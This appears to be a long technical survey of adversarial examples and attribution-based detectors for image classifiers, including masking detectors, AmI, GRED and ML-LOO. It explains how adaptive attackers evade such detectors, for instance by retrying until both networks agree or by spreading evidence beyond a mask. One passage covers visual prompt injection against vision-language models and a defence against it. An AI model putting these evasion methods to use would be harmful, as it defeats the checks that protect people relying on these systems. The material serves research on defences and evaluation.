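Even a score that correctly identifies what a model relies on may point to something that looks meaningless. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that predict the true label but that people can't perceive. They use "feature" for any number f(x) computed from the whole input. For labels of +1 and −1, their definitions are:

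- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input.
- A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

For instance, suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image is on average 0.005 higher for dogs than for cats. Their sum could be a good clue to the label, even though nobody would notice the difference. An attacker could reverse that difference by shifting every number by 0.01.

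To find out whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with incorrect labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
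|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the strongest evidence. If the rule labels every dog "frog", a network that learned from visible shapes would label test dogs as frogs and be wrong almost every time. The accuracy of 43.7% must therefore come from the small alterations, which contain patterns that also occur in real frogs.

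Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. They also showed that not all adversarial examples work this way. When they made examples that fool one network but not others of the same design, training on them gave only 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. These examples exploit quirks of a single network and are fragile. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label in about 86% of cases, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks. Such examples were common when the attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255, but there were almost none at 8/255.

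The invisible patterns may overlap with the visible ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the invisible patterns are small parts of recognisable features, such as a dog's nose.

These findings are a problem for detectors that treat human-visible features as the true evidence, as AmI does with faces. An ordinary network may reach the correct label partly through patterns people can't see, so a clean image can look suspicious. An attack can use the same kind of pattern, so the importance scores for an attacked image need not look abnormal. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while the model relies on such patterns, so a defender who wants both has to change the model.

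### Training models for faithful scores

Adversarial training is one way to do this. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. But such gradients can also help an attacker reconstruct a recognisable face from the model. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.1% to 87.8%.

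Another option is to edit a trained network. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) adjusted a BlockMNIST network's weights using one image with the irrelevant content removed. This reduced a measure of leakage in its IG maps from 3.597 to 2.417 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.03%. Penalising unstable IG scores during training reduced leakage only to 3.417, and accuracy fell to 94.14%. Editing still left about two-thirds of the leakage, and the defender had to know which content was irrelevant.

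*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) introduces DiET, a method that doesn't require knowing this in advance. DiET searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the network's output nearly the same when a plain colour replaces the rest. It then retrains the network to give the same output whether or not those other pixels are replaced, while staying close to the original network's predictions. It repeats these two steps, keeping fewer pixels each time.

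They prove that the ideal version of this procedure finds the true evidence, but only if the network predicts as well as the data allow and the evidence is not redundant. If two cues always appear together and either is enough to predict the label, the smallest sufficient set keeps only one of them. The guarantee therefore does not cover redundancy that an attacker has planted.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on two datasets where they knew the relevant pixels. Hard MNIST places a digit on a coloured background with smaller distracting digits. In the chest X-ray dataset, every healthy case had a barely visible patch of noise added, and the network relied on that patch alone. The researchers also tested networks deliberately trained so that their gradients misleadingly pointed to the top-left corner of every image, with no loss of accuracy. The table shows the overlap between the highlighted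 pixels and the relevant ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The FullGrad method also uses gradients from inside the network.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Hard MNIST, manipulated | X-rays | X-rays, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |

DiET withstood the manipulation much better than the other two methods. On the X-rays, however, the pixels it correctly identified were those of the planted patch, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. The manipulation took place during training, before DiET retrained the network. Bhalla and colleagues did not test an attacker who changes the input to fool both the retrained network and its importance map.

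## A detector that masks the most important pixels

The masking detector of Jha and colleagues masks the features that an importance map ranks highest and checks whether the label changes. The defender doesn't have to judge whether the map itself looks normal. The method relies on the hypothesis that false labels depend on only a few features. The published results fit that hypothesis, but a simpler explanation may account for much of them.

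### Masking in growing steps

The detector ranks the features of an input x by integrated gradients (IG), with a black image as the baseline. Let T(δ) be the features in the top fraction δ of the ranking, and let G(x, M) be the input after every feature in the set M returns to its baseline value. The causal neighbourhood of x contains every input that results from masking some or all of T(δ):

N(x, δ) = { G(x, M) : M ⊆ T(δ) }

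An input is δ-robust if the model gives every member of this neighbourhood the same label. Nobody could test them all. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the top 20% contains 157 of them, and there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to mask some of those. Jha and colleagues test a single chain of growing masks instead:

1. Compute the IG scores for the predicted label and discard features that score zero or less.
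2. Sort the remaining features from highest to lowest.
3. Mask a small fraction from the top and classify the result.
4. If the label is the same, enlarge the mask by the same fraction and try again.
5. Record the fraction at which the label first changes.

A low fraction makes the input suspicious.

### Clean images that fail the test

Jha and colleagues present the clean images as robust because 81% of MNIST digits kept their label when the most important 20% of pixels were masked. A detector that flags any image whose label changes under masking would raise false alarms on the other 19%. The table shows both rates. DeepFool is an attack that alters an image just enough to change its label.

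| Images | Share masked | Clean labels changed | Adversarial labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 20% | 19% | C&W 53%, DeepFool 67%, PGD 68%, FGSM 72% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.4% | 33% | PGD 71%, FGSM 71–76%, DeepFool 95%, C&W 97% |
| ImageNet photographs with a printed-style patch | 0.4% | 33% | Toaster 98.1%, baseball 99.2%, banana 99.7% |

If the four digital attacks had altered 100 of every 10,000 photographs, the detector in its ImageNet setting would flag at most 97 of them, along with about 3,267 clean photographs. Fewer than 3% of the flagged photographs would be adversarial. A smaller mask causes fewer false alarms, but masking just 0.1% of the pixels still changed the labels of 18% of clean photographs.

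The detector works best against patches. The percentages cover only attacks that fooled the classifier. Out of 1,000 photographs, the banana patch fooled it on 347, of which the detector missed one. The toaster patch fooled it on 376, with seven missed, and the baseball patch on 747, with six missed. The baseball patch measured 50 × 50 pixels, and the network, InceptionV3, normally takes images of 299 × 299. A 0.4% mask therefore covers at most about 360 pixels, or a seventh of the patch. Masking that much nearly always changed the label, so these patches did depend on a small part of their area. Detection became harder when Jha and colleagues enlarged the patches from 25% to 40%.

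### Why a label might change under the mask

Attacks such as DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest change that flips an image's label, so they tend to stop just past the point where it flips. Almost any disturbance could then flip the label back, whether or not it masks important pixels. This is consistent with the ImageNet results, where the detector caught 95–97% of DeepFool and C&W images but only 71–76% of those from FGSM and PGD. It doesn't explain why C&W images were the hardest to catch on MNIST.

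Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, give a mathematical reason to expect the pattern in detectors that use gradients. Suppose there are two labels, and let d be the lead of the predicted label, meaning the difference between the two logits. The gradient of the loss is then

|∇L| = |∇d| / (1 + eᵈ)

If ∇d stays the same, a lead of 0.1 gives a gradient about 70 times as large as a lead of 5. Large gradients therefore mark inputs that have barely crossed a boundary. A detector that Li and colleagues trained on gradients alone was 95–97% accurate on CIFAR-10 against DeepFool, C&W and DDN, which all seek small changes. Against PGD, which moves images further, it was 51–52% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. An attacker can exploit this weakness with C&W too, by raising its confidence setting.

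Covering parts of an image without using importance scores has a similar effect. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) slides a dark square across an image and averages the uncertainty of the classifier's predictions. Predictions were less stable on average for adversarial images than for clean ones, and this difference alone gave a detection accuracy above 62% in most tests and up to 96.5%. However, images from PGD and three related attacks behaved much like clean ones.

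Masking a pixel also removes its original value, not just the attacker's change. Suppose a linear model takes a small colour image made up of 3,072 numbers and gives each a weight of 0.1, and an attacker raises every number by 0.01. Masking 12 of the numbers, or 0.4%, removes only 0.012 that the attacker added to the score. If those numbers were originally 0.5, masking them also removes 0.6 that came from the original image, which is 50 times as much. A label that changes after masking is therefore weak evidence that the attack depended on the masked pixels. Masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels would have been a useful comparison, but Jha and colleagues don't report one.

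There is also evidence against the claim that false labels rest on few features. For example, ML-LOO is based on the observation that importance scores are more widely spread for adversarial inputs than for clean ones.

### Testing only the largest mask

Jha and colleagues state a theorem that would make the search even shorter. Under this theorem, if any input in the causal neighbourhood gets a different label from x, the input with all of T(δ) masked must also get a different label. One test would then cover all 10⁴⁷ masks. They restrict the theorem to features with positive scores and say it follows from monotonicity, the property that including such features can only help the predicted label.

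Positive IG scores do not guarantee monotonicity, however. Consider a model that gives the positive label when s is above 0:

s = 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 3.5x₁x₂

| Features masked at (1, 1) | s | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Positive |
| x₁ | −1 | Negative |
| x₂ | −1 | Negative |
| Both | 0.5 | Positive |

The gradient for x₁ is −1.5 + 3.5x₂, which rises from −1.5 to 2 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and averages 0.25. The same holds for x₂. Both IG scores are therefore positive, so both features belong in the restricted neighbourhood. Masking either feature alone changes the label, but masking both restores it, so a detector that tried only the largest mask would not flag this input.

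The theorem can also fail when every feature helps the predicted label, because features may also help a rival label. Suppose the predicted label and its rival have logits of 5 and 4. Masking one feature changes the logits to 3 and 4, and masking a second feature as well changes them to 2.5 and 1. Neither logit rises, but the label changes and then changes back. The theorem holds if monotonicity means that a larger mask can never restore the original label, but that definition assumes what needs to be proved.

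Growing the mask in small steps avoids some of these errors. In the two-feature example, the algorithm would mask one feature first and detect the change. However, it still never masks the second-ranked feature without the first.

### Planting more evidence than the mask removes

A more serious weakness is that an attacker can choose how widely to spread the support for a false label. Suppose the true label leads by t before any tampering, and the attacker's changes add c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ c₃ and so on to the false label. If the mask removes the K largest of these and nothing else, the false label survives whenever

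c₍K+1₎ + c₍K+2₎ + … > t

Let t be 10 and let the mask cover 40 pixels, which is 0.4% of a 10,000-pixel image. Two attacks could each add 20 to the false label:

| Attack | Lead of the false label before masking | Lead after masking 40 pixels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels add 2 each | 10 | −10 | Flagged |
| 200 pixels add 0.1 each | 10 | 6 | Passes |

The attacker is now in the defender's position in Globerson and Roweis's deletion game, and benefits from the same strategy of spreading the evidence.

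How hard this is depends on the attacker's limits. An attacker using a sticker has to print a larger one or add a second. The first option is consistent with the finding that larger patches were harder to detect, and the patch detector SpaNN addresses attacks with more than one patch. An attacker under an L∞ limit changes every pixel anyway, so they can spread the support without changing more pixels. The defender can respond with a larger mask, but that would raise the false alarm rate on clean photographs, which is already 33%.

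Jha and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack. They generated adversarial images to fool only the classifier, then checked whether the detector flagged them. An attacker who knew the method could compute the mask at every step and optimise the image so that the classifier gives the same false label to both the full image and the masked copy. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not foolproof, and they ask that future attacks include such a test.

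### Turning the test into a confidence score

The same group developed the idea into a measure of how far to trust a prediction. Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), generate many randomly masked copies of an input and report the fraction that keep its label. They choose feature j for masking with a probability based on its attribution Aⱼ and its value xⱼ:

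P(j) = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|

These probabilities add up to 1, so the algorithm as written masks about one feature per copy. That would make it especially easy to defeat with redundant evidence.

The division by xⱼ comes from a theorem that Aⱼ/xⱼ approximates the model's sensitivity to feature j. The proof drops the nonlinear terms, which can matter a lot. In the earlier model min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the ratio is 0.5 for each feature, although both gradients are 0. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2019) raised this objection, noting that IG is attractive mainly because it can give high scores to features whose gradient is zero.

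A threshold of 0.85 on the metric would wrongly reject about 30% of clean MNIST digits and accept 19% of clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, none of which shows a digit. Attacks such as FGSM, PGD and C&W lowered the confidence scores, but none of these attacks was designed to evade the metric. Another reviewer warned that an attacker who knew about the IG map could produce adversarial examples with high confidence, and doubted that IG maps of ImageNet photographs are sparse. According to the paper, a few features dominate the attributions for any decision. If so, concentration would be a poor way to tell false labels from true ones.

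Other researchers have considered the metric for safety-critical uses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists it as a possible monitor for machines in operation, provided someone first justifies the accuracy of the attributions. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric for Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Breast Histopathological Images* applies it to tissue images altered by attackers who cannot see inside the model.

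### Two defences that faced informed attackers

Li and colleagues tried to repair adversarial images as well as detect them. Repair requires recovering the true label, which is harder than changing the false one, and simple masking may achieve little. In their first experiment, setting the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients to zero reduced the success rate of three attacks from 100% to 64–67%. Masking 10% reduced it only to 78–79%, because the larger mask destroyed information that the classifier needed.

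Their full system, GRED, uses two neural networks to detect attacks, one reading the image and the other its gradients, and trusts whichever is more confident. For images that it flags, it relies on a copy of the classifier trained on images with high-gradient pixels randomly replaced. Li and colleagues tested the detector against attackers who knew all about it. They count an attack as defeated if it succeeds less than half the time, so a C&W success rate of 47% on MNIST counts as a win for the defence. Three attacks exceeded even that threshold:

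| Attack | Success rate | Average L2 change without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, any wrong label, MNIST | 94% | 0.787 | 10.252 |
| DeepFool, any wrong label, CIFAR-10 | 73% | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| DDN, chosen label, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.450 | 0.618 |

Li and colleagues argue that these were not real failures. That is reasonable for the MNIST attack, which needed 13 times the distortion and left obvious noise, but unconvincing for the last attack, which always succeeded with changes only 37% larger. They object that the last attack took 40 hours instead of one hour on 10,000 images, but that is about 14 seconds per image.

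*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) masks the less important neurons inside the network. It ranks neurons by their importance to each label. One version does this by deleting each neuron and measuring how far the label's logit falls. The network processes every image twice. The first pass produces a provisional label, and the second keeps mainly the neurons that matter to that label. If the provisional label is wrong, the second pass keeps neurons that matter to the wrong label, so the defense adds random noise to the image in the first pass.

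They tested this weakness with nine attacks, including six prepared on the undefended network, and counted the defense as failing on an image if any of the nine succeeded. The table gives the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and under all nine attacks together.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.17% | 56.12% |
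| Neuron masking | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Neuron masking with noise | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Without the noise, masking seemed to add 2.4 percentage points under the standard test but added nothing against the informed attacker. With the noise, masking added 1.8 points. Noise alone and random masks made almost no difference, so the ranking of neurons contributed, but most of the robustness came from the adversarial training.

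### Masking defences in 2025 and 2026

Retraining a network on masked images did little to protect it from PGD. In *Explainability-Driven Defense* (2025), Wang, Uddin and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which turns gradients from a late layer into a heatmap of image regions, to decide which parts of the training images to keep sharp and which to blur. At all but the weakest attack setting, PGD reduced the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, while the retrained network scored about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the retrained network scored about 1%.

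Recent work on AI models that answer questions about images better supports the claim that attacks depend on few features. These models convert an image into a sequence of vectors called image tokens. In a visual prompt injection, an attacker alters the image so that the model gives a response the attacker chose. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) masked short runs of tokens in such an image. Masking most runs made no difference, but masking a few particular ones made the attack fail.

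Their defence uses gradients to find the most influential 5% of tokens and sets them to zero. On three small models from 2023 and 2024, it cut the average success rate of one family of attacks from 91–100% to below 2%, with almost no loss of ability on ordinary tasks. However, about 25% of attacks succeeded when the response the attacker wanted began with the same word as the model's normal answer, compared with 1% otherwise. Zhang and colleagues prove that their scores rank tokens correctly in this situation if the model is locally linear, so either that assumption fails in practice or removing the top tokens is not always enough. They leave adaptive attackers to future work. The obvious strategy for such an attacker is to spread the injected signal over more than 5% of the tokens.

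*Concept-Based Masking* (2025) also leaves adaptive attacks to later research. Its method masks the pixels behind the visual concepts that most influence a prediction. It outperformed PatchCleanser, a leading patch defence, without needing to know the patch's size. The paper warns that a patch could manipulate the concept scores and so move the mask elsewhere.

A defender can remove that opportunity by fixing the masks in advance. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) places masks on a grid, so an attacker cannot move them by tampering with importance scores. It also trains the classifier on signs covered by pairs of these masks, which should make masking a clean image less likely to cause a false alarm.

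## AmI and the check against recognisable facial features

AmI compares the network with an altered copy that relies more on recognisable facial features, rather than masking the image. Tao and colleagues assume that correct identifications depend on these features and false ones do not. In one example, an attack makes a network mistake the actress Isla Fisher for the actor A.J. Buckley, although her facial features look almost unchanged. They argue that the false identification must come from other parts of the network's computation, so the copy should not repeat the mistake.

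### Finding the neurons for a nose

Tao and colleagues applied AmI to VGG-Face, a network that distinguishes more than 2,500 people. AmI finds the neurons tied to the nose in two steps:

1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses. In each layer, select the neurons whose output changes by more than the median.
2. Copy the original nose onto other people's faces. Select the neurons whose output changes by no more than the median.

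Neurons selected in both steps become "witnesses" for the nose. AmI repeats this on ten photographs, and does the same for the mouth and each eye. No feature has more than 19 witnesses in any layer, although layers contain 64 to 4,096 neurons. AmI swaps noses rather than blanking them out because blanking would find neurons that respond to whether a face has a nose, which doesn't help tell people apart.

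Tao and colleagues checked the witnesses by training a small classifier to tell from the witnesses' outputs whether an image contained a given feature. The classifier was right 93.5–99% of the time on images from the collection used for training. But this tests whether a feature is present, and they had just ruled out a feature's presence as a basis for identity.

### Building the altered copy

The copy has the same weights as the original network, but AmI changes the neurons' outputs layer by layer. Let v be a neuron's output, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' outputs in that layer. AmI weakens any other neuron whose output is above μ:

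v′ = v · e^(−(v − μ)/(ασ))

It strengthens every witness, with min as the lowest output:

v′ = v · [ε + 1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))]

The default settings are α = 100, β = 60 and ε = 1.15, which Tao and colleagues say they chose using 100 clean images. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. If a witness is 10 standard deviations above the minimum, its output is multiplied by 1.30 at β = 60 and by 1.86 at β = 8.

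AmI also trims the edges of some layers' output grids and stretches the rest back to full size, without changing the witnesses. The table shows the share of adversarial images that AmI flagged, with 100 images per attack. Ranges cover two choices of target identity. The weakening column includes the trimming. BIM is a version of FGSM that takes several small steps.

| Attack | AmI | Weakening only | Strengthening only |
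|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97–98% | 94–97% | 8–19% |
| Printed-style glasses | 85% | 71–76% | 16–19% |
| C&W, L0 | 91–95% | 83–89% | 90–94% |
| C&W, L2 | 99% | 97–99% | 97–100% |
| C&W, L∞ | 97–100% | 96–97% | 76–87% |
| FGSM | 91% | 86% | 46% |
| BIM | 90% | 87% | 41% |
| *Clean images flagged* | 9.91% | 7.87% | 2.33% |

Strengthening is the step most closely tied to recognisable features, yet on its own it detected few patch or glasses attacks. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, asked why. Trimming may partly explain this. At α = 100, the weakening formula reduces the activation of a neuron 10 standard deviations above μ by only about 10%, whereas trimming shifts the contents of a whole grid.

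The exact choice of witnesses also had little effect on detection. When Tao and colleagues used only the first selection step, which selects many more neurons, the detector caught about 95% of adversarial images on average, compared with 94% for the full method. The results differed mainly in false alarms, which rose to 20.41% of clean images. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence that false identities bypass facial features, because, as with masking, an attack that has barely crossed a decision boundary may fail after almost any disturbance.

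### Whether networks recognise faces as people do

AmI's assumption has some support. Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, found that VGG-Face and people used similar information, mostly coarse patterns, to judge whether a face was male or female. However, judging identity is a different task. *What makes you, you?* (2022) tested identity recognition by swapping parts of faces between photographs. Swapping the eyes affected recognition much more than swapping the nose or mouth, which had barely any effect. Cues outside the face, such as hair, also helped recognition.

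The nose and mouth may therefore contribute little to identity on their own. Networks can also use patterns that people cannot see, which could explain some of AmI's false alarms. Attackers can tamper with the recognisable features too. AmI missed 15% of attacks that used glasses, which cover the area around the eyes.

### Retrying until the copy agrees

Carlini defeated AmI with a simple attack. The attacker picks a wrong identity at random and, using only the original network, makes an image that the network classifies as that person with high confidence. The image passes if AmI's altered copy of the network also classifies it as that person. Otherwise, the attacker starts again. The attack took a median of 25 attempts and eventually succeeded on every image, reducing the detection rate to 0%.

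This result is compatible with the published detection rates. If every attempt has the same chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts implies that the chance is about 2.7%. AmI would then reject about 97% of individual attempts, close to the 97–100% that Tao and colleagues reported for C&W attacks under an L∞ limit. Tao and colleagues counted single attempts, whereas Carlini counted images and allowed repeated attempts on each.

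Carlini calls the attack oblivious to the defence. The attacker does make each image without using the detector, but needs a copy of it, or a way to query it, to choose an image that passes. Because Tao and colleagues published their code, an attacker can retry in private. Retrying would be riskier against a live system that locks people out after a few alarms. The attacker also accepts any wrong identity, so the attack does not show how hard it would be to impersonate a particular person.

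Carlini kept every pixel change within 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. Tao and colleagues gave him that figure privately, because their paper doesn't specify a limit or what the attacker knows. None of the three published reviews mentions the possibility of an attacker who knows about the detector.

### Why related networks make the same mistakes

Agreement between two networks is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. AmI's two networks share all their weights, so an image that misleads one with high confidence is likely to mislead the other. If AmI's changes can reduce a false identity's lead by up to 3, for example, an image on which that identity leads by 1 may fail the check, but one on which it leads by 10 will pass. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing defences with high-confidence adversarial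 examples made on the undefended network.

The number of retries also suggests that the mistakes are related. If the copy picked one of 2,500 people at random, it would agree with the original about 0.04% of the time. The estimated rate of 2.7% is more than 60 times as high.

Even networks with less in common can share weaknesses. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 families of backbones, which are pre-trained networks that developers adapt to new tasks. Attacks made using only the backbone often worked nearly as well as attacks made with full access to the classifier. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also found that an attack's success on a second network depends heavily on how the two networks are related.

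A detector can still be useful when it compares related networks, if it compares more than one label. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared two networks that analyse street scenes, one drawing boxes around objects and the other tracing their outlines. Attacks often carried over between networks with similar backbones, but the two outputs then differed in the number, position and type of objects. The best pairs detected attacks with an AUC of 0.999.

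Chen and Petit's team also tested an attack that tried to make the two networks' outputs agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.91 for clean images, 0.34 when the attack only targeted both networks, and 0.52 when it also optimised agreement. The street-scene detector's AUC fell only to 0.95. AmI is easier to fool because the attacker needs the networks to agree on just one name. A better way of optimising agreement might still weaken the street-scene detector.

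Forcing agreement can also make an attack less effective. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) studied a detector that checks whether a classifier's decision stays the same when the input changes slightly. As the attacker put more weight on keeping the decision stable, detection collapsed, but the attack also fooled the classifier less often.

### A different setting for each attack

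Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could not reproduce AmI's detection rates with the published code and default settings. They matched the rates only by choosing β separately for each attack. In the table, "first" means the target was the first identity on the network's list, and "next" means it was the one after the correct identity.

| Attack | Published rate | Rerun at β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
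|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender has to choose β before knowing which attack will come. The rates in the table come from five different settings of β, and any single setting may not achieve them all. Lowering β can also raise the detection rate simply by making the copy less accurate, because a copy that named the wrong person for every photograph would catch every attack. Each detection rate should therefore be reported with the false positive rate on clean images at the same setting, which Ma and Ye do not give. In their guide, Carlini and Athalye warn that testing a defence on the attack used to tune it is likely to overstate its robustness, and they recommend showing how the detector's threshold affects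 clean images.

Ma and Ye conclude that the original rates came from adjusting β. Their evidence does not establish this, because adjusting a parameter separately for each attack makes it easy to match almost any rate. In the original tests, weakening without strengthening caught 94–97% of patches, compared with 19% and 40% in the rerun, which suggests that something besides β was different.

Software may explain part of the difference. Ma and Ye report that results varied with the operating system and the framework, the software library that runs the network. For one attacked image of person 1997, the original network output 32 in all three environments they list. The altered copy of the network also output 32 under Caffe, so AmI missed the attack, but it output 845 and 722 in two PyTorch setups, so AmI flagged the image.

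The evidence is thin, with only three or four successful attacks in each environment, and the images attacked successfully are not always the same across environments. The evidence about operating systems is especially unclear. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023), an earlier version of the study, lists four results for Caffe on Windows, and the 2025 paper lists the same four under Linux. Either one label is wrong or changing the operating system made no difference.

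### Whether β = 5 restores detection

Ma and Ye also claim that AmI detects Carlini's attack if β is 5. They used his code to generate 6,705 attacked images and sorted the results by whether each network identified the person correctly.

| Original network | Altered copy | AmI's response | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Passes | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | Flags | 10 | 4,948 |
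| Wrong | Right | Flags | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong person | Passes | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong person | Flags | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI flagged 6,268 of the 6,705 images, including all 1,320 that fooled the original network. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 failed attacks, which the original network still classified correctly, so an alarm is weak evidence that an attack has worked. The altered copy's output differed from the original's so often largely because the copy was nearly always wrong, identifying the right person in only 437 images (6.5%).

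The 92% comes from images that an attacker had altered but the original network still classified correctly. Ma and Ye describe these images as benign, but the figure is not a false positive rate for clean images, and a defender might well want to know about failed attacks. AmI's altered copy of the network may be reacting to the attacker's changes, in which case clean photographs could still pass. Or the copy may be too distorted to recognise anyone, and AmI would then flag most clean photographs too. Running AmI on clean photographs at β = 5 would show which explanation is right, but Ma and Ye report no such test.

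The two columns are also hard to compare. β affects only the copy, so changing it cannot change how many images fool the original network. Yet that number is 13 at β = 60 and 1,320 at β = 5. If both columns describe the same set of images, the 2,441 images left out of the β = 60 column would have to include 1,307 of the successful attacks.

The claimed improvement from 0% to 100% is based on only three images. Ma and Ye selected them because they had evaded detection at β = 60, so the detection rate at that setting was bound to be 0%. The default setting caught 10 of the 13 successful attacks in that column. Ma and Ye criticise Carlini for considering only attacks that AmI missed, but an attacker's aim is to find such attacks.

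None of the 1,320 successful attacks passed at β = 5, so retrying at random would probably take far more than 25 attempts. However, Ma and Ye did not design an attack for the new setting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that an adaptive attack must account for any change made to a defence after its first evaluation. For AmI, the attacker could optimise the image against the original network and the β = 5 copy together, much as ADV2 targets a classifier and its importance map. The strengthening and weakening formulas are smooth, so the attacker can calculate gradients through both networks without relying on them to agree by chance.

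## ML-LOO and the spread of importance scores

AmI compares a network with an altered copy of itself, whereas ML-LOO needs only the original network and makes no assumption about which features a person would use. It detects adversarial images by the wider spread of their leave-one-out (LOO) scores, which Yang and colleagues call "feature disagreement". They conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region, where deleting a single pixel can change the output a lot.

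### A six-pixel example

The simplest version of the detector uses only the network's final output. It computes the LOO score of every feature, takes the interquartile range (IQR) of those scores, and flags the image if the IQR is above a threshold.

If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image counts as a feature, one check takes 3,073 runs of the network. To reduce the number of runs, Yang and colleagues suggest deleting only a random sample of pixels. They also tried two other measures of spread, the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. The IQR worked slightly better than either.

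Suppose a network with two labels classifies an image of six pixels. The table compares a clean image with an adversarial image that has only just changed label. The predicted label's logit leads by 4 in the clean image, a probability of 0.98, and by 0.2 in the adversarial image, a probability of 0.55. Deleting a given pixel changes the lead by the same amount in both images.

| Change in the lead when the pixel goes | LOO score, clean image | LOO score, adversarial image |
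|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| +2 | −0.02 | −0.35 |

The quartiles of six scores are the second highest and the second lowest. The IQR is 0.03 − (−0.01) = 0.04 for the clean image and 0.24 − (−0.22) = 0.46 for the adversarial one, so a threshold of 0.1 separates them.

The two images differ only in how far they are from the point where the label changes. A wide spread of importance scores, like large gradients, is therefore a sign that the predicted label has only a narrow lead. The detector would also flag an untampered photograph that is hard for the network to classify.

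### Why confident attacks pass, and what hidden layers add

An attacker can avoid the narrow lead by raising the C&W attack's confidence setting. If the false label leads by 4, all six scores in the example match those of the clean image. If it leads by 8, the IQR drops to about 0.0008, one-fiftieth of the clean image's value. Yang and colleagues concede that the IQR of the output scores detects only adversarial images near the decision boundary.

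Their remedy is to measure the spread inside the network as well. A confident adversarial image has almost the same pixels as the original but a very different output, so its internal representation must drift away gradually from layer to layer. Neurons in the middle layers may then still show signs of uncertainty. For a neuron n with output fₙ, the score of feature i is

LOOₙ,ᵢ(x) = fₙ(x) − fₙ(x with xᵢ set to 0)

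This takes no extra runs, because each deletion already produces an output for every neuron. ML-LOO, the multi-layer version, computes one IQR per neuron and combines them by logistic regression:

suspicion = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σₙ wₙ·IQRₙ)))

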